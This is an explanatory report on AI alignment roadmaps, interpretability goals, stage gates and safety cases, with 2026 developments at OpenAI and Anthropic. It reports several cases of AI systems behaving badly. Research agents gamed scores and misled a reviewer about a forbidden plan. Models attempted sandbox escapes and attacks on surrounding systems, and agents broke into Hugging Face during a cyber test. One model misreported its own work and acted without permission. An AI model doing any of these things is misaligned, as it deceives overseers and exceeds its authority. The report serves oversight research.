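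Negotiators with crude tools usually look for a line that is easier to see. In 1963, they left out underground tests altogether. In a companion to the threshold treaty, they needed to separate weapons tests from "peaceful" explosions for digging canals and similar projects. They could not verify a country's intentions, so they counted every explosion inside a declared weapons test site as a weapons test and every explosion elsewhere as peaceful. For AI, the options look roughly like this:

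| What inspectors can establish | Rule they can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a known large data centre is running | Shut it down | People lose harmless uses of AI as well |
| Roughly how much of its compute goes to research and training | Cap that share, for example at 20 per cent | Safety research slows along with dangerous research |
| What individual jobs do | Ban particular methods or experiments | The tools are not ready, and the checks could expose company secrets |

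A deal signed in the next year or two would probably have to use one of the first two rules. Governments that want the third will need to build better tools first, or sign a broader agreement that allows them to narrow it as the tools improve.

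## How do research agendas break "solve alignment" into milestones?

The MIRI halt and Plan A would give researchers time to learn how to align very capable AI. AI companies and their staff have published agendas that break this problem into smaller ones, sometimes with dates. These agendas usually make clear what the researchers will work on, but rarely what result would show that they had finished.

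### Superalignment: four years to a solution

The clearest backward chain is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company wanted AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent, and in July 2023 it gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges. Existing methods relied on people to supervise AI, which stops working when they can no longer judge its answers. OpenAI therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then have it help to align superintelligence. To trust such a system, the team would need:

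- a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge, with AI systems helping to check the work of other AI systems;
- automated searches for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model;
- a stress test, in which the team deliberately trains misaligned models and sees whether its methods catch them.

Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. When Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, asked him where the team should be after two years, he worked back from the deadline:

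| Date | What the team should have |
|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | A solution to the core technical problem of aligning superintelligence |
| Mid-2026 | An automated alignment researcher that is mostly finished, if AI models are capable enough by then |
| Mid-2025 | Techniques it would trust to align that researcher, with mostly engineering left to do |

This leaves about a year for the hardest problem, which is realistic only if AI does nearly all the work. Leike wanted AI to take over 99 or even 99.9 per cent of the tasks. If people still do 1 per cent of the work at their old speed, the project can go at most 100 times faster, however fast the AI is, and if they do 10 per cent, the limit is ten times.

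The four years were a goal rather than an estimate of how long the research would take. Leike said the team wanted the goal to be ambitious but achievable, and early enough for the results to be useful if AI progressed quickly.

In a footnote, OpenAI said the team would not have succeeded until it had also persuaded the wider community of machine learning and safety researchers that its solution worked. Outside judgment is better than the company's own, which Leike distrusted because people easily believe what they have an incentive to believe. But this community has no defined membership or procedure for reaching a decision, and Leike told Filan that experts disagreed even about which research directions were promising.

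Even the compute promise was hard to check. OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that. One of them said the team never learned how the fifth would be calculated. It might have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years without breaking its promise. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

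Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people ten months into its four-year programme. Leike's first milestone was still a year away, so the programme's end is weak evidence about whether the research problems were solvable in time. It is better evidence that a company can withdraw the resources a chain of milestones depends on before any milestone is due. Leike had told Filan that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal, but the team no longer existed by mid-2025.

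### Goals tied to capability instead of dates

*The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) divides the work into three periods based on the arrival of transformative AI, rather than setting calendar deadlines. Bowman roughly defines transformative AI as AI that could replace a person in any job that people can do remotely. He leads a safety research group at Anthropic, but the list is his own view, not a company commitment.

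The period before AI can do these jobs has 19 goals, including better protection against theft of models, tests for dangerous abilities and preparations for a pause. The next period, when AI can do them but is not yet dramatically superhuman, has six. The last period has none. Bowman thinks developers are unlikely to recover from a major error once AI is broadly superhuman, so they must finish everything essential before then.

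By the end of the middle period, developers must therefore have "fully, perfectly" solved alignment or a nearly equivalent problem. At the start, they only need a good solution for the systems they have at that point, because people would probably still catch misbehaviour before it became a catastrophe. Those systems would then do much of the research on the harder problem.

This order still makes sense if transformative AI arrives earlier or later than expected. But Bowman thinks substantially superhuman AI could follow within a few months or years, and developers would have only that long to reach a perfect solution. He therefore wants preparation done earlier. Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which call for stricter precautions as the danger rises, and Bowman wants strong tests for each level ready by the time models reach the level below. He also expects the middle period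 to begin gradually and "somewhat ambiguously". That makes its start a poor trigger, because two companies could reasonably disagree about whether it had begun.

Bowman proposes a demanding test for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy passes if a rival company that adopted it would still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see, even with someone in charge who thinks most worries about advanced AI are nonsense. He calls this the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of such worries.

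Many of Bowman's own goals would fail it. A sceptic could declare alignment "largely" solved on the first day. Bowman recognises the need for outside judges, and thinks the lack of widely trusted organisations to assess companies' claims is the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic cannot address directly.

### Is an automated researcher a safety milestone?

The first goal in *The Checklist* is to stay close to the frontier of AI development, because Bowman thinks Anthropic's safety work depends on access to the most advanced technology. OpenAI now gives a similar reason for building automated researchers. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028.

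In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first target. It defines an intern as an AI system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

This definition has no minimum success rate, no limit on human help and no outside examiner. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent work for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

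OpenAI used an AI system to classify the results and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for debugging code, where someone can usually check whether the program runs. In alignment research, uncertain outcomes may be the most common, so the success rates could be a poor guide to how much the agents would help there.

As defined, the intern is a capability milestone. It specifies what a system can do, but not whether anyone can trust it or what it will work on. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This is true, but the same system can also make AI more capable. The company acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and cannot assume safety will keep pace. Superalignment had a date for both the automated researcher and aligning the systems it would help build,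 but OpenAI now gives a date only for the researcher.

In 2023, Leike argued that automation would help alignment more than capabilities research, because fewer people worked on alignment. But if both fields speed up tenfold, alignment does not catch up. It gains more only if it has useful work that nobody has time to do and the company gives it enough compute. Leike liked "recruiting AI" because a company can expand such a workforce just by buying more hardware, but this makes the division of compute more important than it was for the Superalignment team.

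OpenAI's recent data show how easily compute moves to other work. In August 2026, after new security restrictions on its Astra model, compute allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed compute went to other models. A target for automated research would be closer to a safety milestone if it reserved a stated share of compute for alignment and defined how to count that share.

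### "Most model problems" by 2027

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has a goal more clearly about safety. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic, which he runs, aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worked back from a forecast that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and argued that people should be able to look inside such systems before relying on them.

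Amodei also made a longer-term bet that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. By his estimates, the powerful systems that need the full tool could arrive in 2027, at least three years before it is ready. He proposed chip export controls to give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. Even a two-year delay from 2027 would end before 2030, the earliest date in his range.

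Researchers were still far from their goal in 2025. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the known features were perhaps 3 per cent of the total. In a more practical exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

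Exercises like this can measure progress, but they cannot show that the tools detect "most" problems. That would require knowing how many problems a model has, including those nobody has discovered. Suppose researchers plant 20 faults in a model and the tools find 18, a detection rate of 90 per cent. If the model also has ten natural faults and the tools find only two, the rate for the faults that matter is 20 per cent, but the researchers have no way to know that.

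The latest evidence comes from Anthropic's description of its 2026 alignment goal. Anthropic has high confidence in achieving most of the goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, because applying the techniques to a new frontier model may take longer than the time before its first release. An examination that finishes after the release cannot inform the decision to release, so the techniques must also be fast enough, a condition that the 2027 goal leaves out. Anthropic's description does not show how many problems the tools detect.

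*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that interpretability is not a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though its writer once thought it was. Even if that is right, Anthropic could still meet its 2027 goal of detecting "most" problems, because a tool that found six in every ten would qualify. But nobody should trust a powerful system on the basis of such a tool.

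### Goals that a company can finish

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. The company's safety policy requires such a roadmap. Anthropic intends the goals to be "ambitious, yet achievable" so that they push staff to act.

By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had achieved two of these goals. An update to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* records that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's staff can easily check both, but neither shows that a model has become safer, because launching a project doesn't itself make a model safer and a report reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way.

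For its alignment goal, Anthropic wants people to try to break its arguments that its models are aligned. It admits that the few limited exercises it has held do not yet amount to thorough testing. That admission is useful because it identifies remaining work, but it would be more useful if the company specified how many exercises would be enough and who should conduct them.

The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the roadmap's items are public goals rather than commitments. Public goals can still put pressure on a company, because outsiders can ask whether it met them. But if Anthropic writes the goals, grades its own progress and can revise the list, the roadmap does not pass the LeCun Test either.

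### Why there is no agreed test

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why it is so hard to define success. They work at the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers who want a more capable model can usually measure what they want, then adjust the training and measure again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful AI would cause serious harm if it had the chance, and they cannot safely give it the chance. They have to measure something else and judge how much it reveals:

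| What researchers want to know | What they can measure | How the measure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Would the model deceive people when it matters? | Its answers on an honesty benchmark | It may behave differently outside the test |
| Can interpretability expose a dangerous model? | The share of planted faults that it finds | Natural faults may look different |
| Can AI take over alignment research? | The share of checkable tasks that it completes | The important questions may not be checkable |

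These measures are useful because a model that lies on an honesty benchmark has a problem, and researchers can learn from fixing it. But a good score counts as a milestone only if an argument connects it to the real goal, and experts may disagree about that argument.

Leike told Filan that nobody would deploy a system everyone agreed was misaligned. He worried more about a system that was probably fine but that some experts still doubted, when deploying it could earn its developer a billion dollars a week. In this scenario, the experts ask for another week, their tests are inconclusive, and they ask for one more. Without a test agreed in advance, each week of delay becomes harder to defend.

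### What automated researchers achieved in August 2026

Several of these agendas depend on AI doing much of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. For each fault, the experiment ran as follows:

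1. Four AI agents survey the existing research.
2. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 each propose a way to retrain a small open model. A monitor checks their code for shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model.
3. Each approved method gets about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip.
4. A separate program scores the retrained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents compare results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

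The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.43 but the geometric mean is 0.33. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the overall score is zero, so an agent cannot succeed by neglecting the difficult ones.

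For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. The costs are easier to compare, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

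A system can outperform people on a benchmark without removing the underlying fault. In separate runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

Another experiment came closer to the Superalignment plan, in which AI helps to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, while the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 chose the data based on how much they improved scores on the same kind of audit.

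Chen and colleagues confirmed that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The study also limits its conclusion to faults that people already know how to measure. It assumes there is a test for when the work is done, whereas the lack of such a test holds up the larger agendas.

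### Can people check what the automated researchers produce?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on automated alignment research could be disastrous even if the AI has no plan to sabotage the research. Developers train AI partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of those may be mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent testing another model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to that model that it is being tested.

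Errors could also be harder to catch because many agents share the same training. Suppose five checks each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent. But if half of each check's failures come from a blind spot common to all five, the chance is about 10 per cent, more than 300 times as high. A safety assessment could therefore be badly wrong even with a correct estimate of each check's reliability.

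The risk grows if each generation of AI helps to approve the next. If each approval has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 per cent.

Human researchers make serious errors too. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Physicists were able to correct that mistake later, but there might be no second attempt if a person or an AI wrongly judges a powerful AI to be safe.

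Leike was optimistic mainly because he thought checking alignment research is easier than doing it, much as a reader can recognise a good paper without being able to write it. Much of the dispute is about how far this holds. It is plausible for an experiment with a clear result, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt it for the tasks that matter most, such as deciding what a large body of evidence implies about a new model. They expect human judgement on these tasks to be systematically flawed.

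Filan also raised a different objection, that the plan may be circular. An AI that can invent new alignment methods has to be creative, plan ahead and understand misalignment well, which could already make it dangerous. Developers might have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could use it. Leike replied that the AI could be very useful on small, well-defined tasks without pursuing long-term goals of its own. Filan pointed out that even choosing the next experiment requires some view of the whole project. Leike proposed including that context in the instructions and letting people judge whether the suggested direction looked good, which again depends on people being able to recognize a good direction.

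Leike also had a strong reason to try automating alignment research. If AI speeds up the work of making AI more capable, alignment research that relies on people alone will probably fall behind. Bowkis and colleagues want better ways to train AI for tasks that people cannot easily check, and do not propose giving up on automation.

The August study suggests that automation could greatly shorten the time it takes to fix a fault once someone has built a good test for it. Building the test may then be the slowest step. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and measuring each of those even once would take many long runs.

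## Which planning tools can put the milestones in order?

A slow step, such as building a good test for alignment, delays a whole plan only if other steps have to wait for it. Engineers have standard tools for finding the steps that would delay a plan, for judging how mature a technology is, and for deciding whether a project may continue. AI companies already use this last kind of tool in their safety policies.

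### The critical path

An invented plan to put monitors in a country's data centres can serve as an example. Its durations are at the optimistic end of the real estimates for verification tools.

| Task | Months | Has to wait for | Earliest finish | Latest finish that delays nothing | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a monitor | 12 | Nothing | Month 12 | Month 12 | 0 |
| Test it against attack | 9 | The monitor | Month 21 | Month 21 | 0 |
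| Pass an inspection law | 14 | Nothing | Month 14 | Month 21 | 7 |
| Count the chips | 10 | Nothing | Month 10 | Month 33 | 23 |
| Install the monitors | 12 | The test and the law | Month 33 | Month 33 | 0 |
| Run a joint trial | 6 | Installation and the count | Month 39 | Month 39 | 0 |

To find a task's earliest finish, a planner adds up durations from the start. If the task waits for two others, the planner counts from whichever finishes later. To find its latest finish, the planner subtracts the durations of the tasks that follow from the end date. The gap between the two is the task's slack. The critical path is the chain of tasks with no slack, which here are building, testing, installation and the trial. Together they take 39 months, and a month lost on any of them delays the whole plan by a month. The law could take legislators seven months longer than expected, and the chip count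 could start 23 months late, without moving the end date.

The table also shows where extra money would help. Hiring more engineers to build and test the monitor would bring the trial forward by at most seven months, because the law, installation and the trial take 32 months by themselves. Hiring more people to count chips would not bring it forward at all. Even if inspectors needed the law before they could start counting, as in the licensing example, the count would finish in month 24, with nine months to spare.

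The plan takes 39 months at best, if the monitor passes its first test. If attackers defeat it and engineers have to repeat the nine-month round once, the plan takes 48 months. If each round has an even chance of failing, the average number of rounds is two, so the plan takes 48 months on average. It also has a one in four chance of taking at least 57 months.

Planners can estimate fairly well how long work will take if someone has done it before, but nobody can do that for "solve alignment", and writing "48 months" beside it would only hide the uncertainty. A diagram of the dependencies is still useful because it shows which other steps a delay would hold up.

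Plans with parallel branches tend to slip even when each branch looks fairly likely to finish on time. Installation needs both a tested monitor and a law. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being on time and the two are independent, the chance that both are on time is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. Project managers call this merge risk. Finishing one branch early doesn't help, because installation must still wait for the other. A treaty makes the problem worse. If two countries each need a tested monitor and a law, and each of the four inputs independently has a 70 per cent chance of being on time, the chance that all four are on time is only 24 per cent.

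Slack reduces merge risk. The law in the example does not have to be ready until month 21, and if it has a 95 per cent chance of being ready by then, the joint chance rises from 49 to about 67 per cent. The 49 per cent figure assumes that delays to the two inputs are independent, but a change of government could delay both the law and the funding for the test. If delays tend to occur together like this, the chance that both inputs are on time is between 49 and 70 per cent.

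### Readiness levels

"Build a monitor" could mean making a laboratory demonstration or a product that inspectors can rely on. NASA engineers devised technology readiness levels in the 1970s to make such differences explicit. The scale runs from 1 to 9, and for a meter that detects AI training from power use, it might look like this:

| Level | General meaning | The power meter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principle observed | Researchers notice that training and everyday use draw power differently |
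| 2 | Concept formulated | Someone proposes a meter that tells them apart |
| 3 | Proof of concept | The method works on recorded data |
| 4 | Parts work in a laboratory | Meter and software work together on one server |
| 5 | Parts work in realistic conditions | They work on a rack that runs real jobs |
| 6 | Prototype works in realistic conditions | A complete prototype works in a test data centre |
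| 7 | Prototype works in its operating environment | It works in a commercial data centre |
| 8 | Final system complete and qualified | The production version passes its acceptance tests |
| 9 | Proven in operation | Inspectors have used it successfully under a real agreement |

Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, adapted the idea to machine learning, where they thought developers usually rushed the process. They drew on their experience of spacecraft engineering and wanted a common language for everyone in an organisation who works on a system. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2021) develops the scheme further. Its scale starts at level 0, for new ideas worked out only in theory. To leave that level, researchers must state their principles, hypotheses and research plans with reference to the literature, and say how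 ready their data are. *A Narrow Path* calls for people to develop a theory of intelligence, which would probably start at level 0.

The scale has a serious limit for AI treaties, because an operator who wants to cheat can study a monitor for months and attack its weakest part. The radiation and extreme cold that a spacecraft has to survive do not adapt to its design. Power meters have been at level 9 for decades for billing customers, but the same meters might be at level 3 or 4 for catching a government that feeds them false readings. A roadmap should therefore give a level for a particular use against a particular attacker, and lower it when someone finds a new attack.

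The attacker may also be an AI system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of its strongest models try to escape its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it trains and tests models. Engineers have to prove that a sandbox is secure for each new generation of models, because this year's model may escape a sandbox that contained last year's.

Ordinary use can also expose weaknesses that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, in effect moving the model back a few levels, then built new evaluations and monitoring before restoring limited access.

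### Stage gates and safety cases

The 48-month schedule also depends on planners acknowledging a failed monitor test, even when waiting installation crews make it tempting to go ahead. A stage gate is a review point that a project may pass only if it meets stated criteria. For installation, the decision might be "go" if the monitor catches at least 95 of 100 planted violations and the law is in force, and "no-go" if an attacker forges a reading without detection. Any other result would mean another round of testing. Planners should write these criteria before the test, because once the result is in, 91 may look close enough to 95.

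AI companies apply the idea through capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards before the company may release it or, in some cases, continue developing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept of policies that set these thresholds in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

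OpenAI published the first version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, that December. Under its two main rules, quoted in CNN's *OpenAI says its board has final say on safety* (2023), OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. The highest category was "critical". The later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the severe harm it aims to prevent as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

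A gate also needs a rule for when to measure. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, compared the companies' rules by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. OpenAI required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore require six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for longest under Google DeepMind's rule.

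Crossing a threshold means the company needs more evidence of safety. It can organise this evidence in a safety case, like those *A Narrow Path* would require before deployment. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to a given context, so a case for one use of a model does not cover another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development, including training, as well as deployment.

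A simple safety case for continuing a training run might claim that the run will not cause severe harm. It could support this by claiming that training does not reward harmful behaviour, that the model cannot leave its sandbox, and that monitors would catch an attempt in time to stop it. Each claim needs evidence, such as a review of the training data or a record of failed escape attempts. Reviewers can then challenge a specific claim instead of arguing about whether the model seems safe. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such arguments, expects that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages and would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

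That limit is hard to establish. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the American nuclear regulator's requirement that reactor designers show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Nuclear engineers can calculate this partly from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI model's motives. Testing alone would take a very large number of runs. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is:

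(1 − 0.0001)^*n*

This falls to 5 per cent only after about 30,000 runs. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which might not be true if the model can recognise tests. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that developers may not be able to make watertight cases for very advanced models before they are able to train those models, and that pauses are therefore likely to be necessary.

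### How the gates held in 2026

OpenAI's framework treats a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then in development. Without waiting for proof that Astra had reached this level, it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

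The announcement followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also tightened its monitoring, and staff must now pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

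OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Most users would get a version that refuses dangerous cyber requests. A small group of testers would get its advanced cyber abilities first, followed by more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

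In another test, the models could attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but a perfect record over, say, 300 tests would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, a widely used model could fail many times very quickly.

The gate delayed Astra and restricted its release, but its criteria for reopening were a weakness. Although OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in advance, it says it held back the larger training runs while it "established higher bars" for the security of their environment. Raising security requirements after learning of a new danger is sensible, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI could have said at the start of the pause which results would end it.

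In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later releases.

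This gate stopped a finished product, which is stronger evidence than a delay. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. If so, the decision served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest, and it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous but very profitable model.

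A release gate also comes too late to prevent harm during development, such as the Hugging Face incident. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI was describing a safety review at each step from research to internal use to public release.

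Anthropic had loosened one of its gates earlier in the year. Anthropic says an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy implied a commitment to pause if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to show they were safe. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse had already pointed out in September 2025 that the policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a less cautious company was overtaking it.

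The exception is defensible, since a company that stops alone can be overtaken just as a country can. But it applies when the race is closest, when companies are also under the most pressure to take risks. A lead is also hard to measure, and two companies that are roughly level could each use the other as a reason to continue.

### Who may open the gate?

Projects are usually safer when many people can halt work but few can let it proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends this arrangement for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, though a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. To pass a checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case to an expert board and win a supermajority of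 its votes. The checkpoints would come before and after the main phase of training, before internal use, and whenever the team wanted to give the model more access to other systems.

OpenAI's September guidelines give the decision to senior managers. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, that someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must first look for holes in it and write a dissent, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them has a veto. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

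A veto for each reviewer makes a large difference if the reviewers think independently. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60 per cent chance of spotting that a run is unsafe:

| Rule | Unsafe runs stopped | Safe runs stopped, if each reviewer wrongly objects 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65% | 3% |
| Any one veto | 94% | 27% |

The veto stops many more unsafe runs but also produces more false alarms. Most of the benefit disappears if the three reviewers rely on the same tests or fear missing the same deadline. The blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power. An earlier commentary, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, makes a similar argument using the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but could not stop it.

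Outsiders have gained some access, but OpenAI still decides whether to proceed. On 16 November 2026, the company signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against the company. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

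Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. The restrictions matter because employees often know about problems that no test has measured.

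OpenAI has also asked for rules that it could not change alone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such a law could give a regulator the power to keep a gate closed when a company wants to open it. Under the companies' own policies, a company that wants to pass a gate can rewrite the criteria, as Anthropic did in February.

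## How do roadmaps set their deadlines?

The criteria at a stage gate determine whether a project may continue, but they don't determine when someone has to start building the safeguards. That date comes from the same subtraction as in the licensing example, with a margin added:

latest start = capability arrival date − lead time − margin

Planners can set a start date by estimating when AI will reach a given capability, then subtracting the time needed to build a safeguard and a margin for errors in both estimates. If they expect AI to automate AI research in mid-2031, need three years to build a monitor and want a one-year margin, they have to start by mid-2027. Few roadmaps give all three numbers, and some base their dates on something else.

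### Where the dates come from

IFP's advice on cyberattacks nearly follows the rule. Given America's eight-month lead, IFP estimated in August 2026 that by the end of the year Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at cyberattacks. That left the United States about four months to strengthen its defences.

One defence IFP recommends, a national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source code, would take three years. To finish by the end of 2026, it would have had to start at the end of 2023. It may still be worth starting late, because each patch helps as soon as someone installs it. By contrast, a treaty monitor is of little use until the whole system works.

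Other plans, including the MIRI agreement and Plan A with its 2029 deal, base their deadlines on a forecast of when AI R&D will be automated, without subtracting a stated lead time.

Politics can also set the deadline, as a summit did for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. A summit gives officials a reason to finish, but its date doesn't depend on when a danger will arrive. Elections create the same problem. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo discusses a decision that an American president might face in 2028 or 2029. His median forecast in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028. The next president takes office in January 2029, so on that forecast a campaign that waited for a more sympathetic president had a roughly even chance of being too late.

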